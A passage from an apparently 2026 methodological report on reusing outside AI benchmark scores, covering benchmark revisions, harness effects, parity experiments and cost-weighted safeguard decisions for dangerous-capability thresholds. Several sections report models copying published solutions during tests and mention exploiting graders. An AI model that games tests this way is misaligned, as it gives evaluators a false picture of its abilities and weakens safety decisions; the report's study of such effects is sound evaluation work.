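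Removing tasks raises a model's score if the model mostly failed them and lowers it if the model mostly solved them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a hard subset of the physics benchmark CritPt, made by taking the 70 problems in the benchmark's second version and dropping the 30 that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. A model that solves those 30 and 12 others scores 60% on the full set and 30% on the hard subset with the same answers. A lab that has the old results task by task can recompute the score on the remaining tasks without running the model again.

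Repairing faulty tasks usually raises scores, because the typical fault is a wrong answer key or a missing instruction that makes correct work fail. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a June 2026 revision of this benchmark of very hard mathematics problems corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose and rankings stayed broadly similar. A repair lowers scores if the old task gave away its solution or its tests were too lenient. Either way, new instructions change the task, so the lab has to run the model again.

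New grading can raise or lower a score. Artificial Analysis (2026) made the grading of several tests more robust in August, and scores rose slightly, but the change of grader on DRACO could shift scores by 10 to 25 points. If the lab has kept the model's answers, it can regrade them with the new grader.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows the practical difference between a grading fix and a repair to a problem. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two of the set's 48 problems, each worth about 2 points. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch AI re-graded saved answers and found that five model configurations had solved the problem. The other was in the problem statement, so Epoch AI ran the corrected problem on every model that had scored above 10%. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high effort solved it. Both had also solved the first problem, so the two fixes together raised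 their scores by up to 4 points and left most other models' scores unchanged.

Access rules set what a model may consult during the test. Closing access to published solutions lowers the scores of models that had been using them. The lab cannot tell from saved answers what a model would have done without that access, so it has to rerun the whole test. Rerunning only the tasks the model had solved would take less compute, but it would find only losses, including those due to chance.

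An old result is therefore still good evidence about the new version if the maintainers only removed tasks or changed the grading, and the evaluator kept a full record. Most outside evaluators publish only a total score, so others can't convert their old results in either case.

### SWE-Bench Pro V2

SWE-Bench Pro gives a coding agent a real code repository and written instructions, and hidden tests grade the agent's changes. The public set had 731 tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a revision, released in October, that repaired 391 of them and discarded 89, leaving 642. AI agents searched for faults, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging what they found. The team accepted new instructions only if a second engineer could solve the task from the revised text alone. The team also applied stricter shared grading to all 642 tasks and removed agents' internet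 access during the test.

| Defect in the old version | Repaired | Discarded | Effect on old scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions never mention | 119 | 22 | Too low |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Too low |
| Grading software or test environment is faulty | 228 | 19 | Too low |
| Instructions give away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 | Too high |
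| Tests miss part of the required change | 1 | 33 | Too high |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Unclear |

The repairs are much more likely to raise scores than lower them. Of the 391 repairs, 357 fixed defects that could make a correct solution fail, and 19 fixed tasks that were too easy. The discarded tasks are more evenly split, with 46 that could fail a correct solution and 37 that were too easy. These counts indicate the direction of the change but not its size, because a faulty grading file may never have altered a result.

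Discarding tasks could by itself raise or lower a score by several percentage points. A model that solved 439 of the 731 old tasks scored 60%. Its score on the 642 remaining tasks would be 68% if it had failed all 89 discarded tasks, and 55% if it had solved them all.

No published pair of scores shows the total effect for one model in one harness. Dan and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code before the final repairs and again on the finished V2, but they published an overall score only for V2. They do report partial effects. The old grading software could not grade 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, and counted them as failures. No runs failed in this way under the new software. In a set of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, every configuration tested on the old version had failed 18. After the repairs, all the frontier systems solved 15. The team had found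 some of these faults by looking at failed runs, so the systems might have done better on a few of the tasks in a second attempt even without a repair.

Comparing scores from different papers would be misleading. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), GPT 5.4 scored 59.9% on the original benchmark, while GPT-5.6 Sol scores 95.5% on V2. Repairs to the benchmark may explain part of that 36-point gain. Dan and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 30% of the original tasks were broken. If all of those were impossible and the rest were sound, GPT 5.4 had already solved about 86% of the sound tasks, and the repairs could account for 26 of the 36 points. This is an upper estimate because some broken tasks were too easy and because losing access to published solutions lowers scores on V2.

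V2 scores are also compressed near the maximum. The eleven systems in the main results score between 87.2% and 99.4%, and the best fails only four tasks. A lab would therefore have to correct old scores on the ability scale used in anchor-task linking.

### Why one correction does not fit every model

Closing access to published solutions is the change with the best before-and-after evidence, and its effect varies widely between models. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* compares the same models on the original SWE-Bench Pro with and without such access. Dan and colleagues report larger effects in two cases. In their own work, a frontier model had copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of those once they closed access. They also describe SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the benchmark, in which 186 of one model's passes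 became failures after access was closed, while 15 failures became passes, a difference too large to be due to chance.

| Model | Change in score after access closed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.5 points |
| GPT 5.4 | −3.3 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −3.7 points |
| Frontier model in the V2 work | about −16 points |
| Model in SWE-Bench Pro Verified | about −23 points |

The last two figures are converted from task counts, assuming that each comparison covered all 731 tasks. The V2 figure leaves out any failures that became passes.

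Even the smaller changes affect comparisons between models. With access, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 were almost tied, at 54.0% and 53.7%. Without it, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 4.5 points ahead.

A lab with only the first three rows would subtract about 2 points from any old score. The three changes have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, so Chen and Ibrahim's formula would give a discount of about 0.44, and the 500 outside tasks in the running example would count as 220. With all five rows, the average correction is 9 points and the standard deviation is 10 points, so the 500 tasks count as 20. Five cases are far too few to settle how large the correction and discount should be, and people are more likely to report a large drop than a small one. But a lab could not have seen from the first three rows that the next model might lose 16 or 23 points.

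The lab also cannot correct a score by subtracting the share of tasks on which a model used a published solution. For GPT 5.4, *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* counts direct use in successful runs on 5.3% of tasks, but the score fell by only 3.3 points. The model could evidently have solved some of those tasks unaided. Subtracting this share can also remove too little, because the count misses indirect use.

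Closing access during a test does not affect what a model learned in training. The V2 tasks come from public repositories, and their solutions are older than the models tested, so memorization could inflate scores on both versions.

To correct each model's score separately, the lab needs anchor tasks, but a thorough repair of the benchmark leaves few of them. The next table counts the tasks whose own content stayed the same in each of three recent revisions.

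| Revision | Tasks in the new version | Unchanged tasks | Share unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| FrontierMath v2 | 338 | 203 | 60% |
| METR's time-horizon suite, version 1.1 | 228 | 102 | 45% |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 642 | 251 | 39% |

The running example is generous by this standard. The SWE-Bench Pro figure is also too high, because the 251 tasks have new shared grading and access rules. Strictly speaking, V2 has no anchor tasks. A lab that has saved its agent's changes could recover some by running the new grader on its old solutions. It could do this for 474 tasks, the 251 above and another 223 that differ from the old version only in their grading files. This would show the effect of the grading, and a fresh run on the same tasks would show the effect of the access rules, apart from chance variation between attempts.

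Unchanged tasks are not a random sample of the benchmark either. They are probably easier than average, because auditors look hardest at tasks that strong models fail. If so, a model's old score on the unchanged tasks would be higher than its old total, and a lab that compared that subset score with the new total would misjudge the effect of the revision.

### Re-estimating older models after a revision

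The most direct way to measure a new version's effect is to run old models on it, as METR has done. METR defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR added 73 tasks to its suite of 170, removed 15 and updated 53, then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had already tested. The table shows the seven models for which METR lists both estimates.

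| Model | Old estimate | New estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |

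A single correction based on the average of these changes would raise every estimate by about 4%. That would be nearly right for Claude Sonnet 3.7, but it would put the November 2023 GPT-4 at more than twice its new estimate and GPT-5 about a third below its new estimate. The two oldest models fell and the newer ones rose, so a lab could let the correction depend on capability. Much of the variation would still be unexplained, since the estimate rose by 11% for Claude Opus 4.5 and by 55% for GPT-5.

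METR notes that the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals. Six of the seven do, and the old and new intervals overlap for all seven, so a compatibility check based on overlap would have passed every model, including the one whose estimate fell by more than half. The intervals allow for drawing a completely new set of tasks, but the two suites share many tasks, so the intervals overstate how far the results should differ by chance. METR acknowledges this problem for its trend estimates.

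METR also changed its testing software when it revised the suite. To test that change separately, it ran five models on the old tasks in both systems, and concluded that the software explained a relatively small share of the differences. It also ran three models on the revised suite in both systems, and their time horizons were very similar.

METR did not re-estimate every model, partly because re-estimation is slow. One evaluation takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Some older models were also no longer available, and others would have needed major changes to their harness. For GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, METR used the old estimates unchanged in its new long-run trend, which is borrowing at full weight. The doubling time in that trend is still about 196 days. Among models since 2023, where METR could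 use new estimates, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. If the estimates for the three oldest models would also have fallen on the new suite, as they did for both versions of GPT-4, the long-run trend understates how fast time horizons have grown.

Estimates can also change when the tasks stay the same. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model. The correction, described in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. A lab that borrows a published estimate therefore needs to know which versions of the analysis and the tasks produced it.

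### Two scores on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on it with tools. A month earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% in independent testing on HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. A lab might hope to use these two scores to learn whether HLE-Diamond is harder than the original.

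The scores differ in model, version and evaluator. They also differ in tools, because Artificial Analysis runs HLE-Diamond without any. Write m for how many points better Fable 5.2 is than Opus 5.5, t for the combined advantage of Anthropic's tools and other test conditions, and v for how much easier HLE-Diamond is than the original. If the effects simply add up, the two scores show only that

m + t − v = 6.2

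Fable 5.2 could be 6 points better, with the other differences cancelling out. The models could be equally good, with Anthropic's conditions adding 10 points and HLE-Diamond being about 4 points easier. Or Opus 5.5 could be 3 points better, with Anthropic's conditions adding 9.

The usual checks contradict each other on this pair. If both evaluators used every question in their version, the gap is 3.6 standard errors, so the scores would conflict under a significance test but agree under an equivalence test with a 10-point margin. Neither result helps, since nobody expects different models to have the same score.

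Collecting more published scores mostly adds unknowns. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 64.7% on the original HLE with tools. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5 at 55.5%, but an older model answered some of the requests, and the score covers only the 2,158 questions without images. HLE-Diamond has 272 questions with images, and the evaluator warns that its scores on the two sets are not directly comparable.

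Even the original has had more than one version. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* had 2,700 questions. According to Scale Labs, the makers later removed questions that models could answer by searching the web and replaced some of them, which left 2,500. Reviewers for *HLE-Verified* (2026), a separate revision, accepted 668 of the 2,500 (about 27%) without changes. If HLE-Diamond's makers were as strict, few of its questions would be usable as anchors.

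One evaluator could measure v by running a single model on both versions with the same tools and grader. Anthropic could also rescore Fable 5.2 using only its saved answers to any questions that HLE-Diamond kept unchanged. If the evaluator published Opus 5.5's results on the same questions, the two scores would no longer differ in version, but they would still differ in model and test conditions.

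## How much harness and settings move a score

A lab can measure the effect of test conditions by running one model on the same tasks in two harnesses. Several groups published such comparisons in 2026. Some reported gaps of 10 points or more, while others concluded that the harness matters far less than the model.

### Large effects

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which the model stayed the same and the harness changed. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in SEAL, a standard harness applied to every model, and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is almost twice the 4.9-point gap between the first and sixth models in SEAL. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 software repair tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a harness built for such work and 34% in a general-purpose one.

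Zhang and colleagues argue that for long tasks and models of similar strength, the harness often matters more than the model. Much of their evidence comes from public leaderboards and company reports, where large gaps are more likely to attract attention than small ones. These cases show how much a score can change, but they are a poor guide to the typical effect.

Small tests can exaggerate the effect of the harness. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran models in the four harnesses supplied with τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. One model's average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by up to 0.267 between harnesses, equivalent to four of the 15 tasks. But rerunning an identical setup changed one result from 0.733 to 0.867, equivalent to two tasks. If chance usually changes a repeated run by that much, the best and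 worst of four identical runs would differ by about 0.19 on average, so much of the 0.267 difference could be noise.

The same paper describes a harness that did so much of the task that it left almost no difference between scores. In ComtradeBench, a data-collection test, the harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the answer. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. When the models had to do these steps themselves, and the grader compared their records with the true ones, the scores of eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1. Two scores from the original harness would therefore agree almost perfectly but provide very little information about either model.

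### Small effects

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison. It tested eight models on 54 benchmarks using Harbor, software that runs many agents on many benchmarks. Each model ran in a common harness, Terminus-2, and in its developer's own harness (Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI). The researchers estimated an average effect for each model and each harness, adjusting for benchmark difficulty. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model effects spanned 0.451 and the harness effects 0.087, so the range for models was 5.2 times as wide.

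Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

In the study, the task accounted for 31.7% of the variance in individual outcomes (solved or failed), the model for 2.65%, the harness for 0.29% and the pairing of model and harness for 0.36%. The other 65% was variation between runs on the same task.

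Neither result justifies ignoring the harness when a lab borrows a score. Harbor's harness range of 0.087 is nearly 9 points, almost the whole gap in the running example. It looks small only beside the range across models, which is wide because the eight models included both GPT-5-nano and Claude Opus 4.6. Knowing that other models are much weaker doesn't help a lab estimate the score of one particular model.

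### Why the results seem to conflict

The percentages of variance are hard to compare because they are shares of different totals. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, tested five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. They attribute about a quarter of the variance to the harness and its pairing with the model. They analysed average scores within each kind of task, so their total excludes differences in difficulty between individual tasks. The 0.3% for SWE-Bench Pro V2 is a share of a total that includes tasks and reruns. If we leave those out, the harness and the pairing account for 20% of what remains, which is much closer to the *MedicalHarness* result. The corresponding shares in Bulut's two sets of leaderboard runs were 19% and 12%.

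Harness effects also look smaller in percentage points when scores are near 100%. If all tasks are treated as equally hard, Claude Opus 4.5's 9.5-point gain on SWE-bench Pro is about 0.38 units on the ability scale used to link benchmarks, while Inkling's 7.5-point difference between Pi and OpenCode is about 0.72 units. Inkling's difference is one of the largest harness effects on this scale, although the study that reported it is usually counted as evidence that the harness hardly matters. On 51 especially hard tasks from the same benchmark, Inkling solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode, a gap of 22 points.

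A harness can suit one model better than another, and an average across models can hide this. Shi and colleagues also ran nine models on Harbor-Index, a set of 82 difficult tasks from 29 benchmarks. GPT-5.5 scored 8.5 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.8 points higher in Claude Code. Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M3 each scored 2.4 points lower in Claude Code than in Terminus-2. The average gain across the nine models was only 1.2 points. Each of the two losses amounts to two tasks and could easily be chance, but a correction based on the average would clearly be too small for GPT-5.5.

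The effect also depends on the kind of task. Terminus-2 is at a disadvantage on tasks that need images or web pages because it has no built-in tools for them. In the medical tests, Gemma 4 26B scored 77% in Codex on questions about long patient histories, compared with 49% in a harness called ZeroClaw. On clinical calculations, where part of the score is for choosing the right calculator, it averaged 0.09 in Codex and 0.08 in ZeroClaw. A lab that compared these harnesses only on calculations would greatly underestimate the difference on patient histories.

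### Whether two harnesses rank models alike

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied these interactions across existing leaderboards. Their main data were 29,923 runs of 54 models on nine benchmarks, from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They define *inter-scaffold reliability* as a measure of how well two harnesses, chosen at random, agree on the ranking of the same models on the same n tasks:

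reliability = (M + T/n) / (M + T/n + H + E/n)

Here M is the variance between models, T the variance from models' different strengths on particular tasks, H the variance from pairings of model and harness, and E the remaining variation. A value near 1 means that the two harnesses rank models almost identically, and a value near 0 means that their rankings are nearly unrelated. As the number of tasks grows, the formula approaches M / (M + H), so adding tasks cannot remove the disagreement that arises when harnesses suit different models.

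The estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce published research results. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577. Hardy and colleagues had only two or three harnesses per benchmark, so each estimate is rough, but the two benchmarks probably differ.

They also estimated how reliably each leaderboard ranks models across the harnesses one might use. On Online-Mind2Web, running infinitely many tasks would raise this reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. Rankings of fixed model-harness pairs had a reliability of at least 0.935 on every benchmark. An outside evaluator can therefore measure a model very precisely in its own harness and still provide little evidence about how the model will do in the lab's harness.

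Inter-scaffold reliability can miss shifts in score level that matter to a lab borrowing a score. If one harness adds 20 points of ability to every model, the ranking stays the same and the measure can still be close to 1. A high value is reassuring if the lab wants to borrow the difference between two models, but not if it wants to borrow the level. Hardy and colleagues found that actual scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks.

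### Parity experiments

Harbor's developers had to make sure that their own software did not change the scores. To run more than 80 benchmarks in one system, they converted each benchmark's tasks, environments and grading to a common format. Shi and colleagues report that small differences in a prompt template, a default setting or a scoring script can shift a score by several points. They therefore tested each conversion with a *parity experiment*, which is a compatibility check designed in advance:

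1. They choose an agent and a model that can run on both the original benchmark and the converted one, adding the agent to the original if necessary.
2. They run both with the same tools, prompts, sampling settings and limits, usually three times each.
3. They compare the two average scores. The conversion passes if the difference is small enough for the standard errors to explain.
4. If it fails, they look for the fault, fix it and run the experiment again.

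The team used every task where its resources allowed, including all 304 problems converted from the USA Computing Olympiad. It used 100 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and 30 of the 200 in FeatureBench, which tests larger coding projects. It also ran the benchmarks' own reference solutions, which should pass every task. They passed 99.2% of SWE-bench Verified and 97% of SWE-Bench Pro, but only 87% of GSO, which grades the speed of code and is sensitive to timing variations.

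Published comparisons usually report agreement within the noise, because the team repairs conversions that fail and documents the differences it cannot remove. They show how well the finished conversions match, but not how often two independently built versions would match before any repairs. Repeating the experiment also gives a faulty conversion more chances to pass by luck.

A parity experiment can still detect a problem more easily than a comparison of published totals, because both sides attempt the same tasks. If repeated runs are as closely correlated as the two runs on the anchor tasks, three runs of 100 tasks on each side would detect a true 5-point gap about 48% of the time at the 5% significance level. The comparison of totals in the running example would detect it 24% of the time, even though it uses 700 attempts instead of 600.

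A failed parity experiment is also easier to interpret than a gap between two published totals. The agent, model and settings are the same on both sides, so if the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the conversion is the likely cause. Published totals can differ for several reasons, and it may be impossible to rerun either test to find out which.

A conversion can pass and still have faults. Harbor's team often used inexpensive models, such as Claude Haiku and GPT-5-mini, and could have missed faults that affect only more capable models. For several benchmarks, the team compared the original with an earlier conversion and that conversion with Harbor's, so errors in the two comparisons can add up. Human reviewers later examined four tasks from the assistant benchmark GAIA2 and found that the converted version never triggered the events its grader was waiting for, so every attempt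 timed out, whatever the agent did.

Parity also applies only to the agent used in the experiment. If the outside evaluator ran a converted benchmark that had passed the parity experiment, the lab could worry less about the conversion, but it would still have to allow for the difference between the evaluator's harness and its own. The lab could measure that difference with a similar experiment, running its model in both harnesses on the same tasks.

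### From a measured spread to a prior

If the lab cannot run such an experiment, it can use the typical score gap between harnesses in other studies to set τ, the parameter of the commensurate prior that describes how close two true scores are. The nine benchmarks in Hardy and colleagues' analysis are a starting point. The table gives standard deviations in units of ability.

| Source of variation | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
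|---|---|---|
| Harness, across all benchmarks | 0.79 | 0.06 to 1.74 |
| Harness, on a particular benchmark | 0.69 | 0.06 to 1.43 |
| Model-harness pairing, across all benchmarks | 0.36 | 0.05 to 0.61 |
| Model-harness pairing, on a particular benchmark | 0.55 | 0.24 to 0.79 |

Their purpose was to study the reliability of leaderboards, so using these figures in a prior is an extension of their work. It takes four steps:

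1. Add the squares of the four standard deviations, which gives a variance of 1.53 for one harness.
2. Double it, because the gap involves two harnesses, and take the square root. The typical gap is 1.75 units of ability.
3. Convert the gap to points. A change of harness has little effect on tasks that a model almost always solves or almost always fails. Allowing for the wide range of task difficulty in these data, 1.75 units moves a score near 65% by about 20 points.
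4. Calculate τ = 1/0.20² = 25.

If the lab has corrected for the harnesses' average effects on the benchmark, only the two pairing terms remain, so the typical gap falls to about 11 points and τ rises to about 83.

The intervals in the table are wide, so the lab should not treat 25 as a known value. Fitting the statistical model produces thousands of plausible sets of standard deviations. The lab can repeat the calculation for each set and use the distribution of results as its prior for τ. That prior is based on evidence from other models instead of a guess, but the lab still has to judge whether those models and harnesses resemble its own.

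The Holistic Agent Leaderboard mostly compares a general-purpose harness with a specialised one, so 20 points probably overstates the gap between two good coding harnesses. Applying the same kind of conversion to the nine SWE-Bench Pro V2 scores, and removing the variation due to chance, gives a typical gap of about 8 points near a score of 65%. The next table adds Anthropic's comparisons with public leaderboards and Bulut's errors for repeated pairings, and shows how much the outside result in the running example would count in each case.

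| What the lab knows about the two tests | Source of the estimate | Typical gap | τ | 500 outside tasks count as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same harness and same tasks | Anthropic's four comparisons | 2 points | 2,500 | 256 |
| Same harness by name, settings unknown | Bulut's repeated pairings | 6 points | 278 | 52 |
| Different general coding harnesses | Dan and colleagues | 8 points | 156 | 31 |
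| Different harnesses, average effect corrected | Hardy and colleagues | 11 points | 83 | 17 |
| Different or unknown harness, no correction | Hardy and colleagues | 20 points | 25 | 5 |

These are rough figures from different benchmarks, and the first two include some chance variation. They also leave out the variance from a new benchmark version. The lab would have to add that variance before calculating τ, which would lower every number in the last column.

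Only the first row would change the lab's decision on safeguards. The probability that the target score exceeds 65% is about two in three with a typical gap of 2 points, about 19% with 6 points, and about 8% with 20 points, which is almost the same as without borrowing. For this decision, the lab needs to know whether the test conditions matched. If they did not, the exact value of τ matters much less.

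### What evaluators need to publish

To choose a row in that table, the lab needs the name and version of the evaluator's harness and a list of its tools. It also needs these settings:

- **Reasoning effort and sampling settings.** Hardy and colleagues treat each effort setting of a model as a separate model.
- **Limits on time, tokens, turns and single commands.** Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, so the same token limit could hurt it more in the second harness.
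- **The number of attempts and the treatment of failed runs.** In their harness study, Dan and colleagues repeated a run once if it failed after reaching the time limit or because of an infrastructure fault. An evaluator that counted every such run as a failure would report a lower score.
- **The grader and the environment it runs in.** In the same study, 13 runs failed because the agent had built software with one version of the Node program and the grader used another.

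The lab also needs the result for each task and each repeated run to separate a harness effect from chance. Wang and colleagues found that harnesses usually differed more in how often the agent gave any answer than in accuracy on the questions answered under both harnesses. A total score combines the two, but a longer time limit might raise the answer rate without improving accuracy.

When settings are missing, as they are for most published results, the lab has to use the wider gap. The evaluator's identity may give a little information about its usual practices. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found that a model's contributor explained about 9% of the variance that affects rankings on the Open LLM Leaderboard, more than the model's architecture did. But contributors also train their models differently, so this is weak evidence about test conditions.

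A larger outside run would not make up for the missing settings. With a typical gap of 20 points between the outside and lab results, even an outside run with unlimited tasks would carry only about as much weight as five of the lab's own tasks.

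## When the two possible errors have unequal costs

So far, the lab has added safeguards whenever the target score was more likely than not to be above 65%. That rule treats needless safeguards and missing safeguards as equally bad. Suppose the benchmark measures skill at cyberattacks, and 65% is a *dangerous-capability threshold*, a score above which the developer has promised extra protections before release. A false alarm then costs some money and delays the release, while a miss puts a dangerous model into use without those protections.

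### The probability at which to act

Let a false alarm cost 1 and a miss cost C, and let p be the probability that the target score is above 65%. If the lab adds safeguards, its average cost is 1 − p, the chance that they are needless. If it doesn't, its average cost is C × p. Safeguards are the cheaper choice when

1 − p < C × p, which gives p > 1 / (1 + C)

If the two errors are equally bad, the lab should act when the probability is above 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, C is 9 and the lab should act above 10%. Calderazzo and colleagues use the same kind of ratio for clinical trials. They interpret the usual 2.5% limit on the chance that a drug has no benefit as implying that approving a useless drug is 39 times as bad as rejecting a useful one.

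On the internal run alone, p is about 7%, so with C = 9 the lab would not add safeguards. Counting the outside score of 70% at a0 = 0.2 raises p to about 27%, and full pooling raises it to 88%, so either way the lab would add them. If the outside score were 50%, counting it at a0 = 0.2 would lower p to about 0.1%, and the lab would add safeguards only if a miss were several hundred times as bad as a false alarm.

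The discount also affects the decision over a different range than it did under the 50% rule. With C = 9, the lab adds safeguards if the outside result counts as about 21 tasks or more. If the typical gap between two coding harnesses is 8 points, the outside result counts as enough tasks for the lab to add them. If the gap is 10 points, p is very close to the 10% cut-off.

The next table shows how the outside result changes the number of tasks the model must solve before the lab acts, and how often the lab would then be wrong.

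| Outside result, at a0 = 0.2 | Solved tasks needed, out of 200 | Needless safeguards if target is 60% | Missed safeguards if target is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 122 | 42% | 0.3% |
| 70% | 115 | 79% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 135 | 2% | 20% |

A misleadingly low outside score does more harm here than a misleadingly high one. If the target score is really 70%, borrowing from the 50% result raises the chance of a miss by about 19 percentage points. Each miss carries a loss of 9, so the expected loss rises by 1.75. If the target score is really 60%, borrowing from the 70% result raises the chance of a false alarm by 37 points, but each false alarm carries a loss of 1, so the expected loss rises by only 0.37.

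The 10% cut-off already accounts for the harm a miss would do, so discounting low scores more heavily for the same reason would count that harm twice. Discounting high and low scores differently is justified only if one is better evidence than the other.

### Why a high score may be better evidence

An attacker will use whatever prompts and tools work best, so a lab testing for a dangerous capability wants to know what the model can do when someone tries hard to draw out its ability (*elicitation*). A valid high score shows that the model can reach that level in at least one harness, but a low score may only reflect weaker elicitation.

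Published reports seldom let a reader tell how close a benchmark result came to the model's true capabilities. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports on chemical and biological risks and found that many gave some basic information about elicitation, but that readers might need more to judge this.

Weak elicitation can lower a score considerably. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six embedding models on 11 tasks, using about 40 reasonable prompts for each task. Embedding models turn text into numbers for search and classification. On some tasks, the official score of the BGE models was near the bottom of the range across prompts because the default prompt suited them badly. Trying even a few prompts could raise a developer's score by up to 10 points. The models were small, with at most 0.6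 billion parameters, so the effect may differ in size for a frontier model.

Suppose the lab had solved 130 of its 200 tasks, exactly 65%. Based on its own run alone, the probability of being above the threshold would be about 49%. An outside score of 50%, counted at a0 = 0.2, would reduce that to about 3.5%. The lab would then withhold safeguards that its own result clearly justified, which would be a bad mistake if the outside evaluator had used a poor prompt.

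A lab can account for the unequal costs when it defines the target, for example by applying the threshold to the best score the model can reach in any reasonable harness. The evaluator's run is then direct evidence about the target. The new tasks in version 2 seem to lower scores by about 2 points, so the outside result suggests 68% on version 2, with a standard error of about 3 points. The probability that the best score exceeds 65% is then about 85%, with no discount for the different harness. An outside score of 50% would have almost no effect on the estimate, since the best score is at least as high as the model's true score in the lab's harness.

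A cruder option is to use a0 = 0.2 when the outside score is higher than the lab's and 0 when it is lower. This raises the estimate by an average of about half a point when the two tests are equivalent and about 1.4 points when their true scores typically differ by 10 points. The bias is larger if the lab looks at several outside results and borrows only from the highest. The rule may be acceptable for a safety decision, but the lab shouldn't publish the resulting score as its best estimate.

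### When a high score is misleading

The argument depends on the high score being valid, and it may not be. One possible reason is that the model saw the answers in training. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) showed this danger by overfitting versions of the language model T5 to public test sets. These models scored well on parts of the HELM leaderboard but had no meaningful ability to generalize. Similarly, a model that has memorized the solutions to old hacking exercises is of little use to an attacker with a new target.

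Faulty grading can do the same. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, describes a 1,000-question test on which the grading software could read only two of the model Gemma-4's answers. Both were correct. The published scoring method ignored the unreadable answers and gave the model 100.0%, while counting them as failures gave 0.2%. Neither number is a good measure of what the model knows, since some of the unreadable answers may also have been right.

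Such faults can affect low scores too. In SWE-Bench Pro, most of the defects that the maintainers repaired could have made a correct solution fail. But a success is easier to check. In the running example, the evaluator's run solved 21 anchor tasks that the lab's run did not. If the evaluator shares the transcripts, an engineer can read all 21 and see whether the model did the work, found the answer online or exploited the grader. A genuine solution proves that the model can solve that task at least sometimes, whereas a model can fail a task that it is able to solve.

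A stricter objection is that the target score is defined for the lab's own stated test conditions. If the developer's promise is also written in those terms, a high score in another harness does not show that the model has crossed the threshold, but it does suggest that the lab's conditions are too weak to reveal what an attacker could do. The lab should then change the definition for future tests and run its model in the evaluator's harness now. That run costs about $5,300, which is very little compared with the harm from a miss, so a large developer can hardly justify discounting the outside result instead.

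The asymmetry reverses for a product claim. Suppose the lab wants to advertise that its model solves more than 65% of tasks, and a false claim is nine times as bad as a missed chance to make a true one. C is then 1/9, and the lab should make the claim only if p is above 90%. Even full pooling gives a p of only 88%. The lab should also interpret outside scores differently, because the claim is about what an ordinary customer will get. A low outside score suggests that the model needs special treatment to do well, and a high one may come from a harness that few customers have.

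### Selective publication

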